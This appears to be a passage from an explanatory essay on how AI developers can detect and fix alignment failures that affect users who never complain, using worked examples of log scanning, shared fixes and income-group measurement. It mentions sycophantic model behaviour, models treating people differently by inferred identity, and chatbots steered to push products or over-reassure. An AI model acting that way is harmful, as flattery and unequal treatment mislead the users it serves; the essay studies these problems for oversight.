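Despite these problems, AI may do more than human services to protect people who don't complain. A complaint about one benefits clerk won't improve the advice given by a clerk in another town. But when a developer fixes a model, everyone who uses it gets the fix, including people who never knew anything was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company replaced the model for all of them in about a day, faster than any employer could retrain its staff.

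AI also leaves a fuller record than human advisers do. Much of what advisers tell people is never written down, and no supervisor could listen to it all. Sharma and colleagues could check 1.5 million conversations with AI, including those of people who would never have complained.

If software scanned all the conversations in the invented example, caught 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the sound conversations, it would flag 10,800 real failures and 9,880 false ones. People would have to sort through about 20,000 conversations, but the software would find 2,700 failures in the smaller group, where users had reported 30. Even if it caught only half of that group's failures, it would find 1,500, so a company willing to scan its conversations would hardly need complaints to find failures.

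How much a shared fix helps depends on whether the groups have the same problem. Suppose one fault causes 1 per cent of conversations to fail in each group, and another causes a further 2 per cent to fail in the smaller group only. Nearly all the reports (910 of 930) concern the shared fault, so the developer fixes it. The smaller group's failures fall from 3,000 to 2,000, an improvement that its own 30 reports might never have brought about. The remaining failures are all in the smaller group, but because reports have fallen by 98 per cent, to 20, the developer may think the work is finished.

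A fix can also do harm, for example if complaints about false alarms make a health chatbot too reassuring. And a fix only helps people who use the updated model. People on free plans often use a different model from subscribers, and a company that has downloaded a model may keep running an old version. Many businesses also add their own instructions to a shared model. If an airline tells its assistant to promote vouchers, complaints from another company's customers won't change that instruction. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register such goals, so that an auditor could look them up instead of guessing from the conversations.

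Complete logs help only if the failure is visible in the text and someone looks for it. Some questions need experiments as well as logs. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that overseers would like to ask, including whether a model treats people differently once it infers something about their identity. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, plans to train an AI that could help answer these questions.

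None of the field studies discussed here has measured alignment failures by users' income. Sharma and colleagues rated users' vulnerability but not their finances, and the experiments on less educated or poor users used invented people. A developer could ask users who agree to share their conversations what they earn, then compare how often the model failed each income group. If the true failure rates were 1 and 3 per cent, 1,000 conversations from each group would contain about 10 and 30 failures, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If failures were a twentieth as common, the developer would need 20,000 conversations from each group to expect the same counts.
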